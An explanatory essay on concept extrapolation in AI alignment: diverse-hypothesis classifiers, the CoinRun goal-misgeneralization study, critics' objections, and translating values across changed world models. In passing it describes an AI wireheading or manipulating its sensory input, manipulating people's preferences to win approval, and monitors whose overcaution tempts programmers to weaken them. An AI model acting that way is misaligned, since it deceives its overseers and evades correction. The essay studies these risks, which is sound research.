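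At a mix rate of 0%, the two correct rules agree on every unlabelled image, so DivDis's loss is as high for this pair as for two identical heads. ACE can't do better, because the only valid bound is zero. That bound selects no images, so ACE's heads learn from the labels alone, like an ordinary ensemble.

### When the feature has never varied

A feature that never varied in earlier cases produces this situation. Suppose the AI that learned to tell happy humans from sad ones has unlabelled images that also show only humans. A rule that picks out happy humans and a rule that picks out anything that smiles and laughs as a happy human does will agree on every image. DivDis might still separate the smile from some other feature, such as a printed word, and a user might correctly choose the head that relies on the smile.

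Suppose the chosen head is then given an image of a cheerful humanoid robot. It still produces an answer, perhaps a confident one, but the labels, the unlabelled images and the user's choice contain no information about whether being human matters. On that question, only the network's inductive bias has shaped the answer.

One could add the robot to the unlabelled data and train again. This might work if there were many robots and the network could represent how they differ from people. But one robot among 1,000 images gives a mix rate of only 0.1%. At that rate the two rules still share about 0.99 bits of information, and the lowest rate Daniels and colleagues tested was a hundred times higher. Aligned AI acknowledged the problem when it released HappyFaces. Its eventual aim was a method that could detect the ambiguity from a single image, or even from an image the system had only predicted.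 Without the second ability, the system can't flag replacing people with robots as ambiguous until it has images of some robots.

The formal set-up of DivDis leaves such cases out. Lee and colleagues assume that the labelled and unlabelled data are different mixtures of the same underlying domains:

$$p_S = \sum_d w_d^S\, p_d, \qquad p_T = \sum_d w_d^T\, p_d$$

Here $p_S$ is the source of the labelled data, $p_T$ is the source of the unlabelled data, and each $p_d$ is a domain, such as smiling faces marked SAD. The weights $w_d^S$ and $w_d^T$ are domain $d$'s shares of the labelled and unlabelled mixtures. Smiling faces marked SAD have weight zero in the labelled data and a positive weight in the unlabelled data, so they fit the assumption. The robot has weight zero in both.

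Lee and colleagues write that the unlabelled data can be seen as specifying which differences between rules matter most to us. That is sensible if engineers know where they will use the system. For a value concept, though, it means that whoever collects the data has already decided, perhaps without noticing, which parts of the concept can be questioned.

Daniels and colleagues define a human concept as a function that labels every possible input, and concept extrapolation as the problem of reproducing that function on new data. This definition suits faces and birds. But if people haven't yet decided how a concept applies to willing, engineered slaves, there is no complete function to reproduce, and no one could pick the correct head.

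### How well inductive bias fills the gap

If inductive bias settles whatever the data leave open, it matters a lot whether that bias leads to rules people would recognise. The experiments by Benoit and colleagues suggest that it often doesn't, and that small changes in the set-up can determine whether it does.

Benoit and colleagues began with points on a square, where the true rule separates left from right and a misleading rule separates top from bottom. The labelled points came from two opposite quarters, in which the rules agree. They assumed that the first hypothesis was the misleading rule and worked out what the second would be. At a mix rate of 100%, D-BAT finds the true rule, while a version of DivDis that trains one hypothesis at a time finds a diagonal line halfway between the two rules. At 50%, this version of DivDis finds the true rule, while D-BAT finds the exact opposite of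 the misleading rule and so gets even the labelled points wrong.

The same pattern appeared with images that each paired a digit with a car or a truck. Accuracy fell by as much as 30 percentage points when the mix rate moved away from a method's best value. Adding hypotheses didn't make up for this drop either, and nor did changing the weight of the diversity term. On an altered version of CelebA, again with hair colour as the task and gender as the misleading feature, the effect was smaller:

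| Mix rate of the unlabelled photographs | D-BAT | DivDis, one hypothesis at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84.6% | 84.8% |
| 50% | 82.8% | 86.1% |
| 0% | 74.6% | 73.2% |

These are average accuracies, and the results for some groups of people may be much worse. Still, both methods did clearly worse when the unlabelled photographs contained no conflicts.

Another experiment kept the labels fixed and changed only the unlabelled data and the network. The task was to sort small photographs of ten kinds of object into two groups of five. Benoit and colleagues used two artificial sorting rules, one that was easy for a multilayer perceptron (a simple, fully connected network) to learn and one that was easy for ResNet18 (a network designed for images). They kept only the roughly 12,000 labelled photographs on which both artificial rules agreed with the true one. They then made two sets of about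 24,000 unlabelled photographs and trained both networks with D-BAT.

In one set, the true rule always conflicted with the artificial rule the perceptron tends to learn, and conflicted half of the time with the one ResNet18 tends to learn. The perceptron reached 89.2% accuracy and ResNet18 only 56.7%. In the other set, Benoit and colleagues swapped the two artificial rules, and the perceptron fell to 55.4% while ResNet18 rose to 77.0%. Guessing gives 50%, so each network had learned very little about the true rule in the set where it did worse. The data were designed to produce this reversal, so the result doesn't show how often one happens by accident, but it does show that an engineer can't judge a method from the labelled data alone.

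They also used an agreement score to check what kind of rules the methods find. They trained two copies of a network from different random starting points on labels that followed a given rule, then measured how often the copies gave new images the same label. A high score means that the rule fits the network's inductive bias. On the small photographs, random labels scored 0.63 and the true rule scored 0.83. The rules that D-BAT and DivDis found scored 0.82 and 0.81 but were only 60.1% and 57.3% accurate. These rules fit the network's bias about as well as the true rule did, but had little to do with the categories people use.

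Pretraining on ImageNet raised the best DivDis head's accuracy on its worst group of Waterbirds images from 28.9% to 81.3%, and D-BAT's from 25.3% to 59.1%. Agreement scores were high with or without pretraining, so pretraining changed which rules the network learned most easily. This is perhaps the best experimental evidence for the objection, because much of what DivDis appeared to discover depended on features the network had already learned from ImageNet.

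### What the objection leaves standing

Even so, finding a feature that nobody has labelled is an achievement. The HappyFaces images "already separate" expression from text only for someone who knows what to look for. The algorithm doesn't have that information, and a clustering program might just as well group the faces by age or lighting. Ordinary training often fails to find the harder feature, which is why adding the DivDis selection step to an ordinary ensemble helped little on Waterbirds.

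The comparison with clustering doesn't always fit. In the original DivDis test on a square, Lee and colleagues spread the points evenly, so there were no clusters to find, yet two heads still learned rules based on different features. With 20 heads limited to straight boundaries, DivDis covered the whole range of those that fitted the labels, including the diagonal, something Holtman's recipe could not have done.

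Poor scores on HappyFaces would not prove that these methods have a limit in principle. DivDis does badly at low mix rates because of its particular loss, and ACE improved on it there with a different one. The argument about a mix rate of 0% is stronger, since a loss that uses only predictions on unlabelled data can't distinguish rules that agree on all of it. But this argument applies only to methods that depend on unlabelled data. The gradient penalty of Teney and colleagues compares how models respond to labelled images, so it could in theory separate two rules that agree on every available image. When Lee and colleagues tried it on Waterbirds, their implementation scored 33.4% on the worst group, slightly below an ordinary ensemble.

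A separation learned from one kind of example can also carry over to another. Pagliardini and colleagues tested D-BAT on telling cars from trucks, using unlabelled images that contained neither, and it still improved accuracy on the test images. The network had seen cars and trucks in the labelled data, so the situation was far from new, but the unlabelled data didn't have to contain the cases on which the new rule would be used.

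## The reply: producing the right candidate is most of the work

Armstrong agrees that someone or something must eventually pick a rule, but he thinks it is harder to get the right rule among the candidates in the first place. On AXRP, he pointed out that an ordinary network produces one rule and an ensemble produces a few. A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for every rule it can express and adjusts these as data come in. It has a huge number of candidates, but only because its designers supplied them in advance, which Armstrong called "a bit of a cheat".

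The AI that learned from videos of happy people could take its goal to be about the videos or about the people in them. Armstrong thinks that once it has both hypotheses, most of the problem is solved. Its engineers can tell it which one they meant, or it can serve both goals. If it had only the hypothesis about videos, it wouldn't know to ask them which they meant.

The Waterbirds results support him, since the DivDis selection step barely helped an ordinary ensemble that had no good candidate. HyRe is a partial counterexample, because a few labels weren't enough to find the best weights for its 100 heads, so choosing may get harder with more candidates.

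Armstrong also denies that his approach depends on asking people. He calls asking a stopgap for systems far less capable than humans and expects it to fail eventually. Other options are to work out what people would say under better conditions, to act cautiously across the candidates, or to rule some of them out by formula. He would especially like a formula that rules out wireheading, in which an AI takes control of the signal that measures its success instead of succeeding, for example by making videos of happy people. He put the chance that a good enough formula exists at 40%.

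He would accept any extrapolation that people would find adequate and would survive, so he doesn't want every possible one. But as he explains in *What is a definition, how can it be extrapolated?* (2023), a rule that fits all the known cases may still be a poor one to extend. If colour is enough to pick out the dogs in one place, someone who extends that distinction elsewhere will count black rocks as dogs and white poodles as something else. Extending the definition means first working out which of the new things are dogs, then looking for a way to tell them apart from the rest. Diverse-hypothesis methods extend several distinctions at once, in the hope that one of them keeps picking out the right things.

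### Which features come apart

Critics complain that these methods find only the features that the unlabelled data separate. Armstrong makes the same observation but treats it as a useful discovery.

Armstrong's example is double MNIST, which uses a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each labelled image shows either a zero above a zero, labelled "zero", or a one above a one, labelled "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. But the upper left curve of the top zero is also enough to give the right label, and so is nearly every other piece of either digit. He counts hundreds of such features, and each could be a basis for extending the label.

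The unlabelled images narrow down the candidates. If many show a zero above a one, or a one above a zero, the pieces of each digit still go together, and the useful candidates are "top digit" and "bottom digit". If they combine the left half of one digit with the right half of another, the useful candidates are the halves, even though the labelled images are the same in both cases.

For an AI that acts in the world, Armstrong expects the growing world model to serve the same purpose as the unlabelled images. The AI may cause the split itself. In one version of his happy-faces example, it learns to change the text on the images it produces, so it can make a frowning face marked HAPPY. Armstrong wants such an AI to reinterpret its reward whenever its world model or abilities grow in this way.

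This answers part of the objection. If 100 features always occur together, any of 4,950 pairs could later occur separately, and nobody wants an AI that asks about them all. Asking only about pairs that have already separated is sensible for most purposes. But the separations that matter most may not have happened yet, and an AI able to act could cause the first harmful one.

### Cases a system only predicts

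Aligned AI eventually aims for a method that needs only one image, or even a predicted one, which would address much of this. Could imagined cases supply a feature that no observed case shows?

If the system already represents the features separately, generated images could probably reveal the ambiguity. An image generator that has learned about faces and printed words from other pictures can draw a smiling face marked SAD even if nobody has made one before. Engineers could also choose how many conflicting images to generate, which would avoid the trouble DivDis and D-BAT have when the mix rate is wrong. But a generator trained only on the labelled HappyFaces images would be unlikely to draw that face, because the word and the expression always match in those images. It would have to learn from another source that they can differ.

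The cheerful humanoid robot is a similar case. A system that has learned about robots from other sources could generate an example of one that smiles and laughs, and find that its hypotheses disagree about it. This disagreement can show uncertainty about a feature that never varied in the labelled data.

A computer copy of a human mind is a harder case. A model with no concept of such a copy might still build one from simpler concepts, if it represents neurons and computation. A model that also lacks those simpler concepts couldn't represent the case at all.

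Armstrong cites thought experiments in physics, such as riding a cannonball as it falls through the earth, to show how much theory people can get from toy cases. These examples are encouraging up to a point. They use familiar things like falling and weight, and they can expose a conflict between old concepts. But Einstein still needed years of further work to get from such thought experiments to general relativity.

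### The coin that moved

Armstrong and his colleagues extended his approach from sorting images to choosing actions in *CoinRun*, a simple platform game. The character starts at the far left of each level and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. Touching lava or a monster ends the level. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "get to the right" matched the rewards equally well.

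They trained a standard agent on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million time steps, then tested it on 50,000 new levels with the coin in a random place. The agent reached the coin in 59.13% of the new levels. A simple program that always moves or jumps to the right reached it in 55.50%, because the coin is often on the way. In one level the standard agent passed the coin and then kept jumping against the right-hand wall, with the coin visible behind it.

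The ACE agent also began with levels where the coin was at the right. It then explored 50 levels where the coin had been moved. It mostly went right, received no rewards, and kept the images from the first 50 time steps of each level. ACE compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two reward hypotheses, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.

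A person who sees one high-scoring image for each hypothesis can pick the intended hypothesis, which takes a single bit of information. Once the coin hypothesis was selected, the agent trained for another 100,000 time steps on levels with the coin moved, using its own estimate of the reward. A "prudent" version used no human answer and maximised the average of the two hypotheses.

| Agent | Levels where it reached the coin | Gain over always moving right |
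|---|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.50% | – |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| ACE, average of both hypotheses | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
| ACE, after one bit of human feedback | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

Armstrong and colleagues call the last result a more than fourfold improvement on the standard agent, which is correct when comparing the two agents' gains over always moving right. In absolute terms, the ACE agent reached the coin in about 13 more levels out of every 100 than the standard agent did, and it still missed the coin in 28.

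It is hard to say why it missed those. An imperfect reward hypothesis and clumsy play are both possible, since no agent in the comparison trained with the true reward on levels with the coin moved. The ACE agent also had some practice on the new kind of level, which the standard agent lacked, although 100,000 time steps is very little compared with 200 million. Its behaviour in single levels is better evidence that its goal had changed. It turned back for the coin in the level where the standard agent stayed at the wall. In another level, it went straight to a coin near some monsters while the standard agent stayed stuck on the left.

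This is an advance on sorting faces, because the agent had to act on the hypothesis. But it doesn't answer the objection about unprecedented situations, because the coin and the right-hand wall were both visible features of the test levels, the 50 explored levels separated them, and the person who answered knew what the game was about. The single bit also selects only the second hypothesis over the first. "Get the coin" and "touch the small round thing" might produce the same picture, in which case the bit couldn't distinguish them.

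Outsiders could not check how ACE arrived at its two hypotheses, because the algorithm was proprietary and the paper doesn't explain it. Armstrong and colleagues expect later agents to choose the right hypothesis without the human answer, but left that for future papers.

### Serving several hypotheses at once

The prudent agent is a simple case of what Armstrong calls being conservative across hypotheses. Averaging was good enough there because one run through a level can satisfy both goals, but it works less well when the goals compete for resources.

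Suppose that an AI gives a share $x$ of its resources to making real people happy and the rest to videos of happy people, and that each unit of resources produces a thousand times as much reward from videos. The two hypotheses then give rewards of $R_1 = x$ and $R_2 = 1000(1-x)$. Their sum is highest at $x = 0$, so an AI that maximised the sum or the average would make only videos. Armstrong suggested on AXRP that one could add the logarithms instead:

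$$\log R_1 + \log R_2 = \log x + \log(1-x) + \log 1000$$

This is highest at $x = \tfrac{1}{2}$. The factor of 1,000 no longer affects the choice, and the first few happy people count for a great deal because the logarithm falls steeply near zero. The universe would contain many pointless videos and many happy people. Armstrong thinks that human values often have diminishing returns like these. He said that nobody knows how many lives the Mona Lisa is worth, but that most people's answers lead to a world with both art and living humans.

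He called the conservative mix a placeholder. It works fairly well when one hypothesis values paperclips, because a large universe has room for both paperclips and flourishing people. But it can't handle goals that are directly opposed. If one hypothesis values the share of people who flourish and another values the share who suffer, the sum of logarithms is highest when half the people suffer.

The number of candidates also matters, because when $k$ hypotheses compete for the same resources in this way, each gets a share of $1/k$. Double MNIST has hundreds of features, so an AI that took every one of them seriously would give only a small share to the goal its engineers intended. The AI could give likelier hypotheses more weight, and Armstrong suggested weighting them by their complexity. If the weights add up to one, each hypothesis's share equals its weight, so whoever sets the weights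 has already done much of the choosing.

A hypothesis that isn't on the list gets no protection. If neither candidate mentions people's freedom, the mix puts no limit on how much of it they can lose. Armstrong is surely right here that producing the right candidate is most of the work, but the same example shows why critics worry about the candidates these methods fail to produce.

### The exchange with Bensinger and Soares

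In 2022, Armstrong and Gorman defended their approach in an exchange with two members of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI alignment organisation. Nate Soares published the exchange in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*. He wrote imaginary dialogues for most of the other researchers he discussed, but he couldn't work out Armstrong's views from the published posts. He sent a draft to Armstrong and Gorman, and they asked him to use their own words.

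Rob Bensinger, the other critic, responded to Aligned AI's plan to offer alignment as a service for limited systems and gradually upgrade it. He didn't expect the methods that make an image classifier more cautious to have much in common with those that would make artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe. He compared the two problems to building a safe bridge and a safe elevator. He agreed that people will need value extrapolation eventually, but he thought the bottleneck was understanding what happens inside AI systems. He also worried that talk of "aligned" image classifiers would give the field a false sense of progress.

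Gorman agreed that aligning AGI is more than a scaled-up version of making narrow systems robust. But she argued that because nobody knows when or where a superintelligence will arise, every AI should have the foundations of alignment beforehand. That means scaling the problem down to something researchers can study today. She said it was only a hope that some of the methods would carry over.

Soares's main concern is what he calls the sharp left turn, when an AI's capabilities begin to work far outside its training but its alignment does not. He compares this to evolution, which selected humans for having descendants, though humans later invented birth control. He asked how work on image classifiers would help with the sharp left turn.

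Armstrong replied that the aim is for the reward function to change at the same moment as the world model, so that a gain in capability immediately brings a change in alignment. He described HappyFaces as a small version of this. The labelled images correspond to the typical environment, where a simple substitute for the real goal works well, and the unlabelled images correspond to the richer world model. When the algorithm finds that two features could explain the labels and generates a candidate for each, it has taken the first step towards better alignment.

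He also claimed, as a side benefit, that when the algorithm queries people about a smiling face marked SAD, they get some insight into the rules it is comparing, even though they can't read the network. This seems true but limited, because the image shows where two rules differ but people still have to guess which features each rule uses.

Soares still didn't see how asking for labels on ambiguous data would help anyone point an AGI at a concept. He listed it among "shallow alignment ideas that are worth implementing", writing that it would be embarrassing not to try and would be a nice extra safeguard if people already knew how to point the AGI at a concept. He viewed the broader idea of model splintering more favorably, and thought it might help with the core problem if it succeeded far beyond his expectations.

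On AXRP, Armstrong said the critics' picture was nearly backwards. He started with the advanced problem of AI alignment and picked image classification as its simplest non-trivial version, to find out what a theory would have to cover. He doesn't plan to build up from images to alignment. If anyone ever applied his work to an AGI, he said, the justification would be a solid theory, not success on images. He told Soares by email that he had turned to experiments because, after many years, he had concluded that philosophy, mathematics and modelling had gone as far as they could, at least for the time being.

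One can judge theory-building by the theory it produces. Armstrong could cite the insight about unlabelled data and the discovery that ordinary gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, can produce several extrapolations. Daniels and colleagues later added proofs about mix rates. These are real results, but they concern features that the unlabelled data already separate, so Bensinger and Soares could accept all of them without changing their minds.

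### From a chosen goal to a trained network

Thomas Larsen offers a more technical counterpart to Soares's complaint in *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* (2022), a survey of the field he wrote with Eli Lifland. He likes that Aligned AI's approach deals with conditions that differ from training, which he considers one of the fundamental difficulties of alignment, but he doesn't see how to combine it with deep learning.

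Suppose Armstrong's methods produce exactly the right reward function. An AI that explicitly searches for the plan with the highest reward could use that function directly. In deep learning, however, engineers use rewards to adjust a network's behaviour during training, and the network ends up with whatever internal goals, if any, produced that behaviour. So a correct account of what people want doesn't by itself give engineers a network that pursues it.

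CoinRun illustrates Larsen's point. The standard agent's training reward was correct, since it came only from the coin, yet the agent learned to go right. The ACE agent learned to go for the coin because it was trained again with the new reward on levels where going right was no longer enough. This is an encouraging sign that engineers can train a selected hypothesis into a network. However, the retraining relied on examples in which the two goals conflicted. If the coin were later separated from another feature that had always accompanied it, such as its colour, the agent could again turn out to have learned the wrong goal.

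Franklin and colleagues argue that concept extrapolation is necessary for alignment. Larsen could accept this, since he disputes only that it would be enough. Armstrong could also answer that a reward function that keeps up with the world model can supply new training whenever a split appears. This works only if the system accepts more training at that point and detects the split before doing something irreversible.

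### Concepts that nobody can photograph

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who works on the safety of brain-like AI, ranks the difficulties in the opposite order from Armstrong. He is cautiously optimistic that a fairly simple monitor could detect when an AI's concepts stop agreeing with one another, such as when its judgments of whether a plan is honest and whether it is helpful diverge in a way they never had before. He is much less sure what should happen after the monitor detects this.

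An image classifier can show a person the picture that confuses it. In an AGI, one complicated abstract concept might separate from another, and Byrnes doesn't know how to write code that would turn this into a question. He considers several ways out:

- The AI could drop any plan that sets off the monitor. That is safe in most circumstances, but if almost every plan sets it off, the AI is useless, and its programmers will be tempted to turn the caution down until it does something.
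- The monitor could shut the AI down and print out its internal state for the programmers to interpret and judge. This needs much better interpretability tools than Byrnes expects to have.
- The AI could itself be motivated to ask, and use all its intelligence to explain the problem. Byrnes finds this attractive, but "ask when unsure" is then one more concept that the AI has to extend to strange cases. Its supervisor might be drunk or dead, or it might ask a leading question.

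Armstrong would accept the last difficulty. He told Filan that corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it, is itself an extrapolation of the familiar concept of a well-intentioned assistant. He sees this as a reason to work on extrapolation first. But it removes a safeguard for Byrnes, because the mechanism that was supposed to catch errors in the AI's motivation now depends on that motivation.

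The two sides disagree partly because they have different cases in mind. With faces and coins, a person can choose in a second once the candidates exist, so Armstrong's ranking is plainly right. If the candidates are two readings of "human flourishing" inside an enormous network, having both is little help to someone who can't tell what either one means.

### Aligned AI's later work

The people behind Aligned AI have continued to work in several directions since 2023. A 2025 paper by Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues made public an algorithm for classifiers called ACE. The CoinRun paper gives too little detail to tell how closely the earlier version resembled it.

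Armstrong, Gorman and two of their co-authors on a primer about concept extrapolation argued in *The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) that EU law should do more about manipulation, because algorithms sometimes "hack" people's preferences and change the person. When a method asks people to choose among hypotheses, a system that can change what they want could get them to approve one they would once have rejected.

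More recently, in a reply collected in *All of Stuart_Armstrong's Comments + Replies*, Armstrong discussed a test of blocking prompts that could help with bioweapons research. He reported that it blocked none of the mundane prompts. He agreed with a reader that the test also needed prompts between the mundane and the dangerous, but he wasn't sure what those would be, because the relevant laboratory skills seem inherently useful for both good and harm. A filter trained only on clearly mundane and clearly dangerous prompts could extend "dangerous" to all skilled laboratory work or to very little of it. Both candidates are easy to write down, but it is hard to decide where between them the line should go.

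## Translating a value concept into a new model of the world

Model splintering, the part of Armstrong's work that Soares found more promising, also covers changes in the features themselves. When a classifier mislabels a fox on snow, colour and shape are still good features for describing the animal, but a physicist who moves from Newton to Einstein has to replace some of the old features. On one view, genuine extrapolation begins only when features have to be replaced. An AI then has to restate its goal using features it didn't have when it learned the goal, which it can't do by choosing among hypotheses written with the old ones.

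The obvious remedy is to translate between the old model and the new one in a way that preserves the goal. Armstrong developed a general formalism for such translations. Peter de Blanc, then at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), had earlier proposed a procedure for finding one.

### From the gas law to the atoms

Armstrong writes a model as $M = \{F, E, Q\}$. $F$ is the set of features, and $E$ is the set of environments where the model works, each described by the values of its features. $Q$ gives the probability of some features given others. For Newtonian mechanics, $F$ includes mass and velocity, and $E$ excludes environments where objects move at close to the speed of light.

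His main example is a gas in a room. The old features are pressure $P$, volume $V$, temperature $T$ and the amount of gas $n$, and $Q$ is the ideal gas law, $PV = nRT$, where $R$ is a constant. In the new model, the features are the positions and speeds of atoms. Many arrangements of atoms correspond to a single pressure, volume and temperature, so there is a mapping $q$ from new environments to old ones that simply discards the extra detail. With this mapping, one can work out what the new model implies about the old features:

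$$Q^*_0(E_1 \mid E_2) = Q^*\big(q^{-1}(E_1) \mid q^{-1}(E_2)\big)$$

Here $Q^*$ gives the new model's probabilities, $E_1$ and $E_2$ are sets of old environments, and $q^{-1}(E_1)$ is the set of all atomic arrangements that correspond to $E_1$. For example, $E_2$ might be "one mole of gas in one litre at 300 kelvin" and $E_1$ "a pressure between 24 and 25 atmospheres".

The test compares $Q^*_0$ with $Q$. If the gas consists of identical atoms that only bounce around, the ideal gas law follows as a statistical summary of their motion, so the two models agree. Armstrong calls this change a pure refinement. The physicist has learned more about the gas, but nothing in the old model was wrong.

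Real gases contain several kinds of atom, which differ in size and in how strongly they attract one another. The van der Waals equation allows for this with two constants, $a$ for attraction and $b$ for size, whose values depend on the gas:

$$\left(P + \frac{a n^2}{V^2}\right)(V - nb) = nRT$$

For one mole in one litre at 300 kelvin, the ideal gas law gives a pressure of 24.6 atmospheres. The van der Waals equation gives about 25.2 for helium and 21.8 for xenon. Since the old features don't record which gas is in the room, no law using only those features could predict both pressures correctly. The physicist has found an error in the old model as well as gaining detail. Armstrong thinks most changes of model are like this, including the one from Newtonian mechanics to relativity, and he suggests measuring how much the two models' predictions differ in typical environments.

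The same mapping can be used to translate a reward function. If $R$ is a reward on old environments, the new reward $R^*$ has to satisfy $R^*(e^*) = R(q(e^*))$ for every new environment $e^*$ that has an old counterpart. Armstrong illustrates this with a factory that sorts red cubes from blue eggs. Suppose the old model records only colour, the reward is the number of red objects, and the new model adds shape. As long as all the red objects are cubes and all the cubes are red, the AI can count red objects, count cubes or take any weighted average of the two counts, and the equation still holds. These rewards differ once a blue cube appears. So the translation can leave the kind of ambiguity that diverse-hypothesis methods are designed to address, and the equation does not constrain the reward in environments with no old counterpart.

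The order of the steps also matters. If the AI moves from its training examples to the wider world while it still perceives only colour, "count red objects" carries over easily. When it later learns to perceive shape, it keeps counting red objects and never considers whether its engineers meant cubes. If it had gone straight from the training examples to the full model, it would have found both readings. Armstrong therefore wants an AI to return to the original training environment each time instead of starting from its latest translation.

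Armstrong is modest about the formalism. He told Filan on AXRP that it can express any change of ontology. This reassured him that the old and new models could be compared at all, but he said that this kind of universality is easy to get in mathematics. Toy examples where extrapolation succeeds are easy to construct, but so are ones where it fails, mostly because there are too many options and a bad choice does too much damage. To construct a successful example, one makes the concept part of the toy world's fundamental reality and the old concept an approximation of it. Physics has mostly turned out to be like that, but Armstrong doesn't think human values are pieces of a single well-defined function. The gas example therefore explains the formalism well but is rather weak evidence that it will work for happiness.

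### De Blanc's corridor

Armstrong's formalism takes the mapping as given, whereas de Blanc (2011) tried to compute it in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. De Blanc uses "ontological crisis" to mean that an agent has adopted a better model in which its goal may no longer be well defined. For example, an agent might have the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, stated in terms of the movement of atoms, and then adopt a quantum model that doesn't include atoms.

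One way to avoid the crisis is to define the goal in terms of the agent's sensory input, which stays the same whatever the agent believes about the world. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because an agent's designers care about what it does to the world. Sensory input is only a proxy for those effects, and the agent may try to manipulate that input.

His method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. For each action $x$, a matrix $T^x$ gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state, and a matrix $A$ gives the probability of each observation in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. The mapping $\phi$ turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states, so it is a matrix with one column per new state. If $U$ is the old utility function, the new one is the average

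$$U'(j) = \sum_i \phi_{ij}\, U(i)$$

where $\phi_{ij}$ is the probability that new state $j$ corresponds to old state $i$.

To find $\phi$, de Blanc also looks for a mapping in the other direction, which he calls $\phi^{-1}$ although it needn't be a true inverse. He wants each model to be able to simulate the other. An agent should be able to start in a new state, translate it into the old model, predict the result of an action there, translate the result back, and get roughly what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also lead it to expect similar observations. The computer therefore searches for the pair of mappings that makes this total smallest:

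$$\sum_x D_{\text{KL}}(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1} T_0^x \phi) + D_{\text{KL}}(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + \sum_x D_{\text{KL}}(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi\, T_1^x \phi^{-1}) + D_{\text{KL}}(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\phi^{-1})$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that DivDis also uses, here added up over the columns of the matrices.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and whose goal is to be at the right-hand end. It can move left or right and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Then it learns that the corridor has five places. The best result of ten runs matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and each place next to an end with its old counterpart. It split the new middle place almost evenly, 0.503 to 0.496, between the two old inner places. The right-hand end kept a utility of 1 and every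 other place got 0, which is what most people would want.

Translating the middle place into the other model and back returns the same place with a probability of only 0.276, so De Blanc's remark that this process nearly recovers a state is generous in that case. This loss does no harm here because the goal is at the end of the corridor. But if the agent had wanted to stand in the second place from the left, it would now consider the middle place about half as good.

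### Two old states and three new ones

The same calculation is less reassuring when the states describe people. Suppose an AI's old model has two states for a person, happy and sad. A happy person smiles 90% of the time and a sad one 10%. The two states are equally common, and moods change at random every day whatever the AI does, which keeps the arithmetic simple. The AI gives a happy person a utility of 1 and a sad person 0.

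Now the AI learns about a drug that makes people smile but leaves them feeling nothing. In its new model, 40% of people are happy, 20% are drugged and 40% are sad. Drugged people smile half of the time. The best mapping is

$$\phi = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

with old states as rows (happy, then sad) and new states as columns (happy, drugged, sad). The middle column follows from the smiles. If a drugged person counts as happy with probability $p$, the old model predicts a smile with probability $0.9p + 0.1(1-p)$, and this equals 0.5 when $p = 0.5$. The mapping also gets the population right, since $0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.5$, and no other $\phi$ does better by de Blanc's criterion. The new utilities are 1 for a happy person, 0.5 for a drugged one and 0 for a sad one.

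A stronger drug improves the translation but makes the result worse. Suppose drugged people smile 90% of the time, and that 30% of people are happy, 20% drugged and 50% sad. Then $p = 1$, and with a suitable $\phi^{-1}$ every term in de Blanc's total is zero. In Armstrong's terms, this is a pure refinement. The mapping preserves everything that "happy" did for the AI's predictions, but it gives drugged people a utility of 1, so the AI has no reason to prefer happiness, which is what people cared about, to the drug.

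The old model was arguably too crude. If it had included the friends that happy people make and drugged people don't, the transition terms would have lowered $p$. This is a reason to start with a rich model, but $p$ would then depend on how much friendship improves the AI's predictions, which needn't have much to do with how much friendship matters.

A mapping can also be too coarse. If an agent rates ten positions on a line from 0 to 9 and then discovers that each consists of a hundred smaller ones, a mapping that places each small position inside one old position gives all hundred the same utility. The agent then has a reason to move from one old position to the next, but no reason to move within one. De Blanc's mapping can make the jumps in utility more gradual because it uses probabilities. But a utility function that rises smoothly and has the same average over each old position would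 fit the old ratings just as well, and choosing it requires some view about how preferences ought to extend.

De Blanc described the method as ad hoc and too slow for large ontologies. He suggested finding out how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes, which might help anyone who wants an AI to do this for them.

### One successor, two or none

Scientists have carried concepts from one theory to another with mixed results. Energy had one clear counterpart in later theories, but Armstrong thinks the four elements of the ancient Greeks had none, although the prediction that a rock thrown into a pond will sink has survived. *Concept and Feature Change in Scientific and Deep Neural Net Representations* (Votsis, 2025) gives the subtler case of caloric, a substance that scientists once thought heat was made of. Caloric doesn't exist, but its defenders were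 right that a body expands when something flows into it and raises its internal pressure. Physicists kept this relation and replaced caloric with kinetic energy. The replacement works for predicting expansion, but it would not help an agent whose goal was to collect caloric.

Mass split in two. Rest mass $m_0$ is the same for every observer, while relativistic mass grows with speed $v$:

$$m_{\text{rel}} = \frac{m_0}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}$$

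where $c$ is the speed of light. At a tenth of the speed of light the two differ by about 0.5%, and at nine tenths the relativistic mass is 2.3 times the rest mass. Brown (2007), in *On the concept of mass in relativity*, reports that use of relativistic mass had been declining for fifteen years and that many physicists now simply call rest mass "mass". They had argued about which definition was more logical and less confusing to beginners, and particle physicists' habits also played a part. Either convention gives the same predictions, so even in physics, predictions didn't decide who inherited the word.

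Such a choice could greatly affect an AI's behaviour. Relativity splits time in the same way, because a year for someone travelling at nine tenths of the speed of light takes 2.3 years on Earth. If an AI's goal is to maximise years of happy life and it counts in Earth years, it has a reason to put happy people on fast spaceships, which hardly anyone would want even though the physics is correct.

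Temperature is perhaps the clearest warning against choosing a concept's successor only by how well it predicts. The concept has two successors, physical temperature and how hot or cold a person feels. Physical temperature is much better at predicting how gases behave, so a mapping fitted to those predictions would choose it. But people heat their homes largely because of how cold feels. A nurse has to attend to both successors, since a patient with a rising fever may shiver under a blanket while the thermometer shows that they are too hot.

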